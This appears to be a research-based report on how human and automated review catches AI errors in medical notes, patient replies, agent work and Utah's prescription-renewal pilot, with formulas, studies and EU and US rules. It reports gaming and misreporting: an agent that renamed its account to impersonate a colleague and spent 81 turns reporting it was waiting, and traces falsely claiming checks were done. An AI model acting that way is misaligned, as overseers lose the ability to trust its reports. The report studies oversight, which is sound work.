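Counting the errors that reviewers miss in a working hospital requires comparing what staff approved with the original recording or message. This is slow, and most workplace studies measure something easier, such as how long review took, how much text reviewers changed, or how often they agreed with the machine's output.

### Dictated notes

In *For the record*, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) reviewed 57 studies of software that helps clinicians write medical records. They cite a study in which human review reduced the share of speech-recognition notes with at least one clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%. That study is *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, by Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), a different team from the one that tested 32 models in *Nature*.

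Physicians at two US health systems dictated the 217 notes in 2016. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers made accurate transcripts from the recordings and compared all three versions of each note with its transcript.

| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Number of such errors |
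|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 138 of 217 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 of 217 (14.7%) | 41 |
| Signed by the physician | 17 of 217 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists cut the number of clinically significant errors by 91%, and the physicians then cut the remainder by about half. The physicians may have had the harder job, though, because the transcriptionists had already missed the errors that reached them. A clinic that gives its physicians an AI tool but employs no transcriptionists has only the physicians' review.

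Some of the errors reversed the meaning of a sentence. For example, "The patient disagreed with this recommendation" became "The patient did agree with this recommendation". Another error reduced a list of four allergies to one. In another note, a physician prescribed oxycodone every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put it back.

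Physicians also signed some notes without filling in gaps that transcriptionists had marked for them. When transcriptionists could not make out a word, they typed question marks around a blank. Sixteen signed notes still contained these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. Review by exception depends on people acting on flags like these.

An error counted as clinically significant if two physicians judged that it could plausibly affect the patient's care, including indirectly through billing or a lawsuit. The researchers did not measure how many patients were harmed. They may also have missed some errors. When two annotators checked the same 33 notes, each missed about 22% of the errors the other found, though most of these were minor changes to everyday words.

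Dictation software tries to write down what a physician said, and the same physician reviews the text. It is not the kind of language model that runs a chatbot. The study is good evidence that two rounds of human correction removed most of the serious errors in dictated notes, but it doesn't show how well one busy clinician corrects a note that a model composed.

### Notes by AI scribes

An AI scribe records a consultation, converts the speech to text, and uses a language model to draft a note from it for the clinician to approve. Unlike dictation software, the model has to select which details are important enough to include.

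O'Kane and colleagues report that models invented content in 1.47% of the sentences in their notes and left out relevant content from 3.45% of transcript sentences. Reviewers rated 44% of the invented sentences and 16.7% of the omissions as major, meaning they could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. That is about 6.5 major inventions per 1,000 note sentences and 5.8 major omissions per 1,000 transcript sentences. A transcript usually has many more sentences than the note made from it, so major omissions probably outnumber major inventions.

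Clinicians who check the draft against their memory of the visit can spot an invented symptom when they read it, but they have to recall a missing one without a prompt. Speech recognition makes this problem worse because it often drops or misrecognizes short replies such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh". If a doctor asks about chest pain and the software drops the patient's "uh-uh", the transcript is missing the answer. People understand such replies easily, so a clinician may not think to check them.

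Clinicians' own notes have gaps too. In one nursing study, half of the patient problems discussed aloud were missing from the record. When researchers compared AI and clinician summaries, the AI left out less but added more irrelevant or invented detail. An unreviewed AI note might therefore be more complete than the clinician's note it replaces, but contain a false statement the clinician would not have written.

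The only before-and-after figure O'Kane and colleagues give for human review is the one from dictation in 2016. They report little research on how much editing AI scribes' notes need. In one simulation, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft. At that rate, a doctor who saw 20 patients would spend an hour and a half editing, which saves time only if she would have taken longer to write the notes herself.

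Many hospitals have reported that clinicians spend less time on notes after adopting a scribe, but most of these studies had no comparison group. In a randomized trial of two commercial scribes, only one did better than usual care, and the changes were modest. Studies whose authors declared financial ties to the product reported time savings more consistently than those without such ties. Results for burnout look better. In the largest survey, the share of clinicians who met the criteria for burnout fell from 50.6% to 29.4%. Lower burnout is a reason to use scribes, but it is not evidence of how many errors remain in the notes.

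### Draft replies to patients

Several hospitals now use a model to draft replies to patients' messages. The clinician sees the message and the draft together and can either start from the draft or write a reply from scratch. The clinician therefore reviews the reply before it is sent, and at the hospitals described below this took about as long as writing without a draft.

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) covers 162 clinicians at Stanford over five weeks in the summer of 2023. When a draft was available, clinicians started from it 20% of the time on average, with each clinician weighted equally. Across all 9,621 replies for which a draft was available, the share was about one in seven. Primary care pharmacists used the drafts 44% of the time, compared with 15% for the physicians and advanced practice staff who worked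 alongside them.

The drafts did not significantly change how long the Stanford clinicians took to answer. But clinicians who completed surveys before and after the pilot reported less exhaustion and a lower task load, which fell from an average of 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale. Only 73 people completed both surveys, and the pilot had no comparison group, so the drafts may not have caused the improvement.

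The San Diego study has a stronger design. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, randomly assigned 52 volunteers to get drafts immediately or three weeks later, and compared them with 70 colleagues who got none. The study covered 10,679 replies. With drafts, physicians spent 21.8% longer reading before starting a reply, and their replies were 17.9% longer. Their writing time did not change significantly.

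In the group that got drafts first, the median reading time rose only from 26 seconds to 31. One of the drafts printed in the study has 103 words, which would take about 26 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. Many physicians therefore probably skimmed the drafts, ignored them, or read them only after clicking to start a reply. The software also added a default statement that the physician had reviewed and edited the message, so the statement doesn't show how carefully anyone did so.

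In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) studied 919 messages from 100 clinicians at a Dutch university hospital in 2024. The clinicians chose the AI draft as their template for 58% of the messages, but by the team's main measure, only 227 replies, about a quarter of the total, kept more than a tenth of the draft. The team suggests that some clinicians may have clicked on the draft by accident.

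That measure may understate how useful the drafts were. The 302 replies that kept almost nothing by that measure typically had a 58% word overlap with the drafts on a second measure, compared with 16% for replies written from scratch. Some clinicians may have cut a draft down to a sentence or two and sent that.

Drafts saved the Dutch clinicians little time because they shortened writing but lengthened reading. Clinicians who kept a good part of the draft spent a median of 74 seconds writing, compared with 88 seconds for those who started from scratch. But they first spent 53 seconds reading, compared with 34 for the others. The median total was 153 seconds with the draft and 157 without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. To save much more time, a hospital would have to get its clinicians to read less carefully or let some replies go out unread. The Dutch hospital's system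 did not let clinicians send a draft without reviewing it first.

### What an edit shows

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 35 studies of drafted replies and found that clinicians in live hospital pilots used few drafts and edited almost all of those they did use. In one pilot described in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

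These numbers do not mean that 97% of the drafts were wrong. In the examples from San Diego, many kinds of change count as an edit. One patient wrote about elbow pain, and the draft suggested that an X-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. The physician replied that an X-ray was unlikely to show much without a recent injury and that she would rather examine the elbow first. She was correcting medical advice, though the original suggestion would probably have done little harm.

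Another draft offered to prescribe a 1.75 mg dose of a drug because the pharmacy had it in stock, and recommended an appointment to discuss the change. The physician instead told the patient that the dose was fairly high and asked about the risk of side effects. This edit may have mattered a lot. The same draft mentioned a "new phenomena vaccine", presumably a slip for "pneumonia", which the physician changed to "the new vaccine". The draft also promised to review the patient's records, but the physician had already done so and reported that no more tests were needed. A count of changed words would not show how much each of these edits mattered.

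Severity ratings are closer to a measure of harm, but they are still predictions. In a simulation described by Hu and colleagues, cancer specialists judged that about 7% of GPT-4's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. The researchers invented the 100 patient messages, no patient received the drafts, and the model dates from 2023. The result is a good reason not to send such drafts unread, but it doesn't show how many dangerous drafts a specialist would let through.

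To find out whether human review reduces harm, researchers would have to rate a large sample of drafts for potential harm, then rate the messages that clinicians sent. The hospital studies in Stanford, San Diego and the Netherlands measured use, time, length or changes in wording instead. None compared patients who received reviewed replies with patients who received unreviewed ones.

The low use of drafts also limits what such a comparison could show. If a clinician writes her own reply instead of using the draft, an error in the draft can reach the patient only if she copies it. At Stanford, clinicians wrote their own replies in most cases where a draft was available. That protection may be lost as drafts improve and clinicians come to rely on them, even if they continue to press the same buttons.

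### People who check agents

Reviewing an agent's work differs from reviewing a letter because an agent may take many actions before a person sees anything. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied how companies handle this. They interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom described systems in production or pilot use.

Among the deployed agents, 68% took no more than about ten steps before a person had to intervene, 47% took fewer than five, and 74% relied on human evaluation. The 68% figure is based on 60 answers and the 74% figure on 31, because every question was optional. The sample also leaned toward the researchers' professional contacts.

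"Human evaluation" includes review before release, but also experts who help test a system during development and users who judge the answers they receive. A customer who notices that a support agent has misunderstood her would count, even if nobody at the company has seen the reply. We therefore cannot tell from the 74% figure how many agents have their work approved by staff.

At one company described in the interviews, an agent investigates failures in computer systems and recommends a fix, and engineers decide whether to carry it out. Other teams have a second model score its confidence in each response. They send low-scoring responses to experts and check a random sample of high-scoring ones, which can reveal errors the second model missed.

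Some errors take a long time to appear. When an agent handles insurance, the first sign of an error may be a financial loss or a delay in approving a patient's treatment. Many teams therefore give agents to their own employees first, because mistakes there do less harm and someone is available to correct them. About half of the deployed agents in the survey mainly served employees.

Pan and colleagues show that developers consider human checks necessary, but they did not measure what the checks catch. Even a record of how often people approved an agent's requests unchanged would be hard to interpret, because a 95% approval rate could mean that the agent was nearly always right or that people had stopped reading the requests.

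An agent's reports can also look normal after something has gone wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A supervisor who saw only those reports might think Alex was slow to answer. To find the mistake, she would have to check who had received the message.

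Wang and her co-authors studied 95 failed runs from public research collections and found that the error typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed. A person reading the log might have used that evidence, but nobody was supervising these runs in a workplace, and the researchers used a language model to classify the failures. The findings suggest where a reviewer should look, but they don't measure how often a reviewer would succeed.

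### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot meant to remove human review in stages. The company Doctronic uses an AI system to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company follows its contract.

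The system may only issue 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of drugs that a licensed professional has already prescribed. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. It passes uncertain cases to a physician, and pharmacists can do the same with any renewal they doubt.

Physicians' involvement in the pilot is supposed to decline, according to Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company. Physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients before anything goes to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the renewals go out first and licensed professionals review every decision afterwards. Difficult cases are reviewed as exceptions throughout the pilot. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, gives the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, which would keep physicians involved for much longer.

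Before the pilot, Doctronic published a study comparing its system with human clinicians. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), the system's diagnosis matched the clinician's in four out of five urgent-care cases, and its treatment matched in 99%. Those cases involved new complaints, so they are weak evidence of how well the system decides whether someone should continue taking a drug for years.

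The first results from the pilot came out in May. ACDIS, an association of clinical documentation specialists, reported them in *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the other 9%, they first wanted more information, such as a laboratory result.

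Out of every 100 requests, the system would have renewed six or seven prescriptions that a physician wanted to look into further. Without review, those renewals would have gone to a pharmacy and been filled unless a pharmacist objected. Many of those patients would no doubt have had normal test results, so this is not a count of patients who would have been harmed. For some, a delay in getting their medicine could have been the greater danger.

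The 91% figure has other weaknesses as a measure of safety. The physicians worked for Doctronic, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small. The state has begun an independent review. The physicians also based their decisions on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a second drug and the system did not ask, the physician and the AI could agree on the renewal and both be wrong.

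A patient's existing medical record might show the drug missing from their answers. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which oversees the pilot, considered making access to that record a condition of the program. For such omissions, better information might help more than having a second person read the same incomplete answers.

After about three months, the office reported that it had heard of no serious safety incidents. According to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, Doctronic rated the risk in cases where its system and the physicians disagreed, and gave no rating above "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, only anecdotes about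 round-the-clock service and help in several languages.

Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions* (2026) reports that the clinicians in charge of Utah's medical licensing said the program had blindsided them. Their complaint is about how the state made the decision, so the program's results cannot resolve it. Other critics worry that patients with addictions could manipulate the system, or that it could miss a drug interaction that a physician would notice. The ban on controlled substances reduces the first risk but does little about the second.

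When these results came out, a licensed professional still had to authorize every renewal, although news reports often call the system autonomous. The absence of serious incidents is therefore a result of supervised use. If the pilot reaches its second phase, the retrospective reviews could show how many questionable renewals had already gone to pharmacies. To learn how much harm earlier review would have prevented, the state would also need to track outcomes for patients in that phase and for a similar group whose renewals a physician still approved in advance.

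## Calculating how much review is needed

Utah's pilot reduces physicians' review after a fixed number of patients. But how much review a task needs depends on how often the model is wrong, how many of its errors reviewers correct, how much harm an error does, and what a review costs. Anyone who can estimate these can compare review arrangements before choosing one.

### Residual error and the break-even point

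The calculation uses five quantities:

- p is the error rate, the share of outputs that are wrong before any review.
- s is the share of wrong outputs that reach a reviewer.
- d is the detection rate, the share of those that the reviewer notices and corrects.
- h is the average harm that an error does, in money or some other unit.
- c is the cost of reviewing one output, in the same unit.

Reviewers correct a share psd of all outputs, so

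residual error = p − psd = p(1 − sd)

When people review every output, s is 1. Review then prevents harm worth pdh per output on average and costs c, so it pays when

pdh > c

If 5% of outputs contain an error (p) and reviewers correct 60% of those errors (d), review corrects three errors in every 100 outputs. Review is worthwhile if the harm from an average error (h) exceeds the cost of about 33 reviews. Published values of d range from 37.5% for online participants questioning GPT-3.5 Turbo to 91% for professional transcriptionists, so a clinic can't just look one up. The formula assumes that the errors reviewers catch are as harmful as the ones they miss. If they mostly fix typing mistakes and overlook wrong doses, pdh overstates the benefit.

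Reviewers can also introduce errors. Let f be the share of correct outputs that they change into wrong ones. Reviewing everything then leaves an error rate of

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

and pays only when

[pd − (1 − p)f]h > c

In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, f was about 18%, high enough that participants introduced more errors than they corrected. Even a small f matters when a model is accurate, because most of the outputs that reviewers see are correct. If reviewers catch 60% of errors and spoil 1% of correct outputs, review makes the results worse when p is below about 1.6%.

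### An invented example

Suppose a clinic's model drafts 10,000 replies to patients and 500 of them are wrong. The clinic can have nurses read every reply or only the 2,000 that software flags. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Arrangement | Replies reviewed | Errors reviewers see | Detection rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | – | 500 |
| Review everything | 10,000 | 500 | 60% | 200 |
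| Flags that catch 70% of errors | 2,000 | 350 | 80% | 220 |
| Flags that catch 30% of errors | 2,000 | 150 | 80% | 380 |

The example assumes that nurses read more carefully when they have fewer replies to check and more of those are wrong. With good flags, they review a fifth of the replies and leave only 20 more errors than if they reviewed them all. Reviewing the other 8,000 replies would take 400 reviews for each additional error removed, which is more than most errors would justify. With poor flags, it would take only about 44 reviews per error.

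The poor flags are barely better than chance, since 2,000 replies picked at random would contain about 20% of the errors. The nurses might also become less alert, because only 7.5% of the flagged replies would be wrong, compared with 17.5% under the good flags. If they caught only 60% of the errors in those replies, 410 errors would remain.

The clinic could not tell these two cases apart by counting flags, because both produce 2,000. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) reports an audit of 56,198 web pages that sent 21,452 records to case review, and it presents that number as a measure of the reviewers' workload, not of how many errors the pages contain. To estimate s, someone has to check a random sample of what the software did not flag. In the invented clinic, a thorough check of 400 unflagged replies would find about 8 errors if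 the flags were good and about 18 if they were poor.

### How software flags an output

A flag can come from the model's own confidence, from disagreement between repeated answers, or from a second model.

Software can measure a model's confidence by using the probability the model assigned to its answer or by asking the model how sure it is. Stated confidence is usually too high. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models are most overconfident on hard tasks and are underconfident on the easiest. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found overconfidence with all three methods it compared, though the scores still helped rank cases. A clinic can therefore have a nurse review the least confident answers, but it shouldn't assume that answers marked "90% sure" are wrong only 10% of the time.

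Many items flagged for human review turn out to be correct. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), experts checked the 40 items about which a model was least confident and agreed with the model on 35. They reviewed eight items for each error they found, which may still be worthwhile if the errors are serious.

To measure disagreement, software asks the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning. If q is the share of answers in each group, the *semantic entropy* is

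−Σ q log q

If three of five answers are "migraine" and two are "bleed", the entropy is about 0.67. If all five are "migraine", the entropy is 0 and nothing gets flagged.

A second model can judge each output instead. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) used one to prioritize translations of English sentences into formal logic for human review. In most tests, results were less accurate where the judge was unsure than where it rejected a translation, partly because it proposed corrections for the translations it rejected. People should therefore start with the cases where the judge was unsure.

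*Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) gives a measured value of s. Its system misclassified 28.5% of cases. About 28% of all cases were flagged for review, and those cases contained about 60% of the errors. If reviewers corrected 80% of the errors they saw, 14.7% of cases would still be wrong. No clinicians took part in the correction step, so the 80% is an assumption.

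### Why confident misreadings escape the flags

These methods rely on some sign of doubt, and a misreading may not produce one. If a model takes "terrible headache" to mean a migraine every time, its answers agree and its confidence is high. A second model may read the message the same way. *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out that five wrong answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0, as do five right ones.

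*AUROC*, a common score for flags, is the chance that a flag ranks a random correct answer as safer than a random wrong one. A coin flip scores 0.5 and a perfect flag scores 1. On a test of common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy. The errors in that test were false beliefs about the world, not misread messages, but the score shows that disagreement among a model's answers is a weak sign of error when the model is consistently wrong.

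*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 16 methods flag unreliable answers to ambiguous questions. The researchers wrote 539 clear questions, each with one right answer, then removed details until nobody could answer without asking what the question meant. A model that answered anyway counted as wrong. Another version of each question accepted any one of several answers. The researchers discarded the least confident answers first and measured how much the rest improved, on a scale where 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is perfect. The table shows average scores across five models for three of the methods.

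| Method | Clear questions | Clear and ambiguous questions | Questions with several right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.26 |

Adding ambiguous questions lowered these methods' scores by between a quarter and a third. Questions with several right answers can make a model look unsure when any of its answers would do, which wastes a reviewer's time. When a model settles on one reading of an ambiguous question, it can look sure of a wrong answer, so nobody sees the error.

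In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) also found that uncertainty scores tracked errors closely on clear questions and only weakly on ambiguous ones. One of their ambiguous questions is "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", which could be answered "anagram" or "dyslexia". They improved the flags by training a separate program to estimate whether a question was ambiguous. But they counted an answer as correct if it fit any recognized reading, so "anagram" would have passed even if it misled someone asking about dyslexia. Flags may therefore do worse on real misreadings than these results suggest.

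Arai and Ren noticed that models similarly overcommitted on hints, often endorsing a reading that was merely possible. None of these studies measured s for hints in real patients' messages. A clinic whose model errs mostly by misreading people, rather than by lacking facts, should still plan for closer to the 30% case than the 70% case until its own sample shows otherwise.

### Flags tested on patient records

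Two models with the same accuracy can need very different amounts of review. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system stated its confidence, and any verdict below a threshold would go to a person. The researchers chose each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half, using

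reliability = (share unreviewed × accuracy of those) + (share reviewed × accuracy after review)

On the first half, GPT-5.4 got 72.8% of the verdicts right without help and Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. To meet a 76% reliability target, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet needed review of 29.6%. Sonnet's confidence predicted its errors better, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.60 for GPT-5.4. The published figures imply that about 16% of Sonnet's unreviewed verdicts were wrong, compared with 22% of GPT-5.4's.

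No person reviewed the cases, so Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up correct. Sonnet would still meet the target if that figure were 68%, but GPT-5.4 would need at least 80.5%, which gives a hospital with hurried reviewers a further reason to prefer Sonnet. The target is low for medicine, since it allows almost one in four verdicts to be wrong.

Comparisons at a single target are rough, because the amount of review needed also depended on details that an accuracy score doesn't measure. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and none gave a workable threshold, so every case needed review. GLM-5.2 reached an estimated 76.2% with review of only 10.9% of cases, but that estimate was too close to the target to confirm with 375 cases. Qwen 3.7 Plus was the best at ranking its own errors but still needed review of 61.9% of cases, because its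 nearest available threshold overshot the target.

Past corrections can be a better guide to which decisions need review than a model's own confidence ratings. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, used GPT-5-mini to read the treatment histories of 136 people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and identify where each new line of therapy began. The model rated its confidence at 8 or more out of 10 for 96% of its decisions, so the ratings were little help in choosing which ones to check.

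The team instead grouped similar treatment changes and counted how often clinicians had overturned the model's decision in each group. The estimated chance that a decision is wrong is

(e + 4π) ÷ (n + 4)

Here n is the number of similar decisions that clinicians have checked, e is the number they overturned, and π is a starting estimate based on how clinicians usually decide such cases. If clinicians overturned 6 of 16 decisions and π were 0.5, the estimate would be 8 ÷ 20, or 40%. Clinicians then review the patients whose decisions have the least support, and the estimates improve as clinicians check more decisions.

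In simulations, reducing the share of patients with an unreviewed error to 5% required reviewing 81.9% of patients when they were chosen at random, 62.2% when chosen by stated confidence, and 44.6% when chosen by past corrections. With perfect flags, reviewing 29.8% would have been enough. These figures assume that reviewers catch and correct every error, so real clinicians would have to review more patients.

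The hardest decisions resemble problems of implied meaning. When a patient stops two drugs and later resumes them, the doctor may be continuing the old treatment after a break or starting a new one because the cancer has returned. The record often doesn't show which, so clinicians work it out from context. The model got 8 of 17 such cases wrong for one common pair of drugs.

### Models as reviewers

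A second model can read every output at much lower cost than a nurse, but it has its own d and f. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured both in 4,551 judgments by five models. In each of 19 tasks, an assistant recommended a restaurant that either met all of a user's criteria or failed one. The reviewing model read customer reviews and had to accept or reject the recommendation. If the recommendation was wrong, one of the reviews showed the error. Sometimes the model also saw a *trace*, an account of the steps the assistant claimed to have taken.

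The reviewers caught at least 99% of the errors on average, even when a thorough-looking trace falsely claimed that the assistant had checked the broken criterion. But detailed traces led some reviewers to reject more correct work. Across the five reviewer models, the rate of wrong rejections rose from 39% without a trace to 60% with a detailed one. Qwen3-Next-80B went from 58% to 96% with the most elaborate trace, while two Claude models changed much less.

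The stated reason for about 60% of the wrong rejections was that it was unclear which restaurant a customer review described. Labeling the reviews eliminated that reason and cut Qwen's rate of wrong rejections from 96% to 65%. In some of the remaining rejections, a criterion was counted as broken only because no review confirmed that it was met. Qwen's confidence was about the same when it wrongly rejected a recommendation (94.4 out of 100) as when it correctly accepted one (94.9), so it could not be used to flag wrong rejections.

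In the invented clinic, a reviewer with these average rates would reject all 500 wrong replies but also 5,700 of the 9,500 correct ones. Nurses who rechecked its rejections would handle 62% of the replies. Without the traces, they would handle 42%, and the reviewer would miss about seven errors. Chen and colleagues calculate that a detailed trace is worth including once a missed error is about 15 times as bad as a false alarm, but they assume that half of all outputs are wrong. At the clinic's 5% error rate, a missed error would have to be about 285 times as bad.

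The near-perfect detection rate comes from errors that were easy to detect because the evidence was always on the screen. Chen and colleagues did not test whether a model notices a hint that another model has missed.

Noticing a problem helps only if someone fixes it. In 31% of the failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues studied, something flagged a deviation, but no response removed the error. The sample contains only failures, so it leaves out runs that a timely flag rescued.

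Models can also miss what people find. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine sets of decisions, some by people and some by models, about which records to keep for a literature review. Only 84 of the 316 eligible records appeared in all nine sets. Seven records appeared in only one set, and in each case people had made the decisions. The comparison could not count eligible records that did not pass the initial screening.

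### Measuring the error rate

Every formula above uses p, and a single test run can give a badly wrong value for it. In *Beyond accuracy*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to fill in a table with eight facts, such as topic and difficulty, about each of 60 medical exam questions. Each model did the whole task three times through its ordinary website in May and June 2026.

GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 made no errors in two runs and produced nothing usable in the third. Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded in one run and refused in the other two. A buyer who tested any of these models once would have concluded that it was either perfect or useless, depending on the run. Repeating the test would reveal this inconsistency better than adding questions, because all 60 answers in a run succeeded or failed together. Three runs are still too few to estimate a failure rate precisely.

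Zhang and colleagues also found an error that is harder to notice than a run that produces nothing. On one question, four models replaced the skill level the examiner had assigned with a different one. The table still looked complete, so a user would have found the change only by comparing the table with the original.

A model's errors may vary more on longer tasks. *The Hot Mess of AI* separates errors that a model makes consistently from errors that change between attempts, and finds that the share that change grows as models spend longer reasoning and acting. Flagging cases where attempts disagree can catch errors that change, but catching consistent ones requires a reviewer who knows the right answer.

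The scoring can vary as well. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), a human reviewer agreed with a model judge on all 50 decisions checked. But the judge had changed its verdict between runs on two of them, and agreement would have been 96% if its other verdict on those two had been used. A clinic that uses a model judge to estimate p should therefore repeat the judging too.

The clinic also needs to test the model on its own texts. In the myeloma study, the model got 28% of treatment changes involving a stem cell transplant wrong, and 5% of the rest. Transplants accounted for 8.7% of the changes, so the overall error rate was about 7%. At a hospital where they made up a quarter, the same model would have an error rate of about 11%, and a review plan based on the published figure would leave more errors uncorrected than expected.

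A modest sample is enough to start. If 20 of 400 randomly chosen outputs are wrong, the estimate of p is 5%, give or take about two percentage points. Running the same 400 texts again shows how much the model's outputs vary, but it hardly narrows the uncertainty about messages the clinic hasn't seen yet.

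## Laws and professional rules that require human review

The EU's AI Act, a US rule on medical translation and an opinion by the American Bar Association all call for a person to oversee or check what a machine produces. None of them sets a minimum share of errors that the person must catch, so a clinic that follows them still has to find out how many its reviewers catch.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

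Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers *high-risk* systems, a legal category that depends mostly on a system's purpose. It includes systems that screen job applicants, assess asylum claims or sort emergency patients by urgency. A general chatbot does not become high-risk just because someone asks it about a headache.

The main duty falls on the *provider*, the company that puts the system on the market. Under the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people who do this job must be able to:

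- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

Under Article 26, the organization that uses the system, known as the *deployer*, must in turn choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

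Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to read every output. Oversight has to suit the system's risks and autonomy, so checking only flagged outputs might be enough for one hospital system and too little for another. Article 14 requires a check of each result only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

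By mentioning automation bias, lawmakers acknowledged that overseers can fail. Their remedy looks weak, since training and reminders have achieved little in experiments. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A nurse may know about automation bias and still have only half a minute to review each draft, because the hospital sets her workload. The duty is also hard to enforce, because an inspector can check that the manual contains a warning but can hardly check what the nurse was thinking when she approved a draft.

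As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and asylum, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The preamble gives delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities as the reason. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private insurer could therefore install a system in November 2027 and use it for years without Article 14 applying. The regulation also relaxed a duty that already applied to all providers and deployers. They previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they must take measures to support that understanding.

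### A label or a review

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required organizations to label AI-written text as AI-generated when they publish it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. They can leave out the label if the text has had human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The law therefore permits unreviewed text if it is labeled.

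Under the European Commission's guidelines (2026), the exception applies only if reviewers know the subject, deliberately examine the substance of the text and at least check the facts. A spelling check, a cursory approval or a review by another AI system does not count. If an editor approves an article and an AI tool then rewrites part of it, the publisher loses the exception. A machine translation of a human-written article can qualify if a person has reviewed the translation.

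The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* notes that the guidelines are not binding, although the Commission intends them to shape enforcement. In July, the European Commission (2026) approved their content but put off formal adoption until all translations were ready. Breaking Article 50 itself can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

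This rule does not cover the chatbot answers that the EBU audited. A news summary that only the person who asked for it can see is not "published", so nobody has to review it or attach this label. A newspaper that posts an AI summary of a town council's decision must do one or the other, but fact-checking might still miss an opinion presented as fact.

### Translations for patients

The US rule comes closest to addressing linguistic difficulty directly. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money, and regulations under it require those programs to serve people with limited English. The government's online code of regulations, in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, sets out when a qualified human translator must review a machine translation:

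- The text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The original contains "complex, non-literal or technical language".

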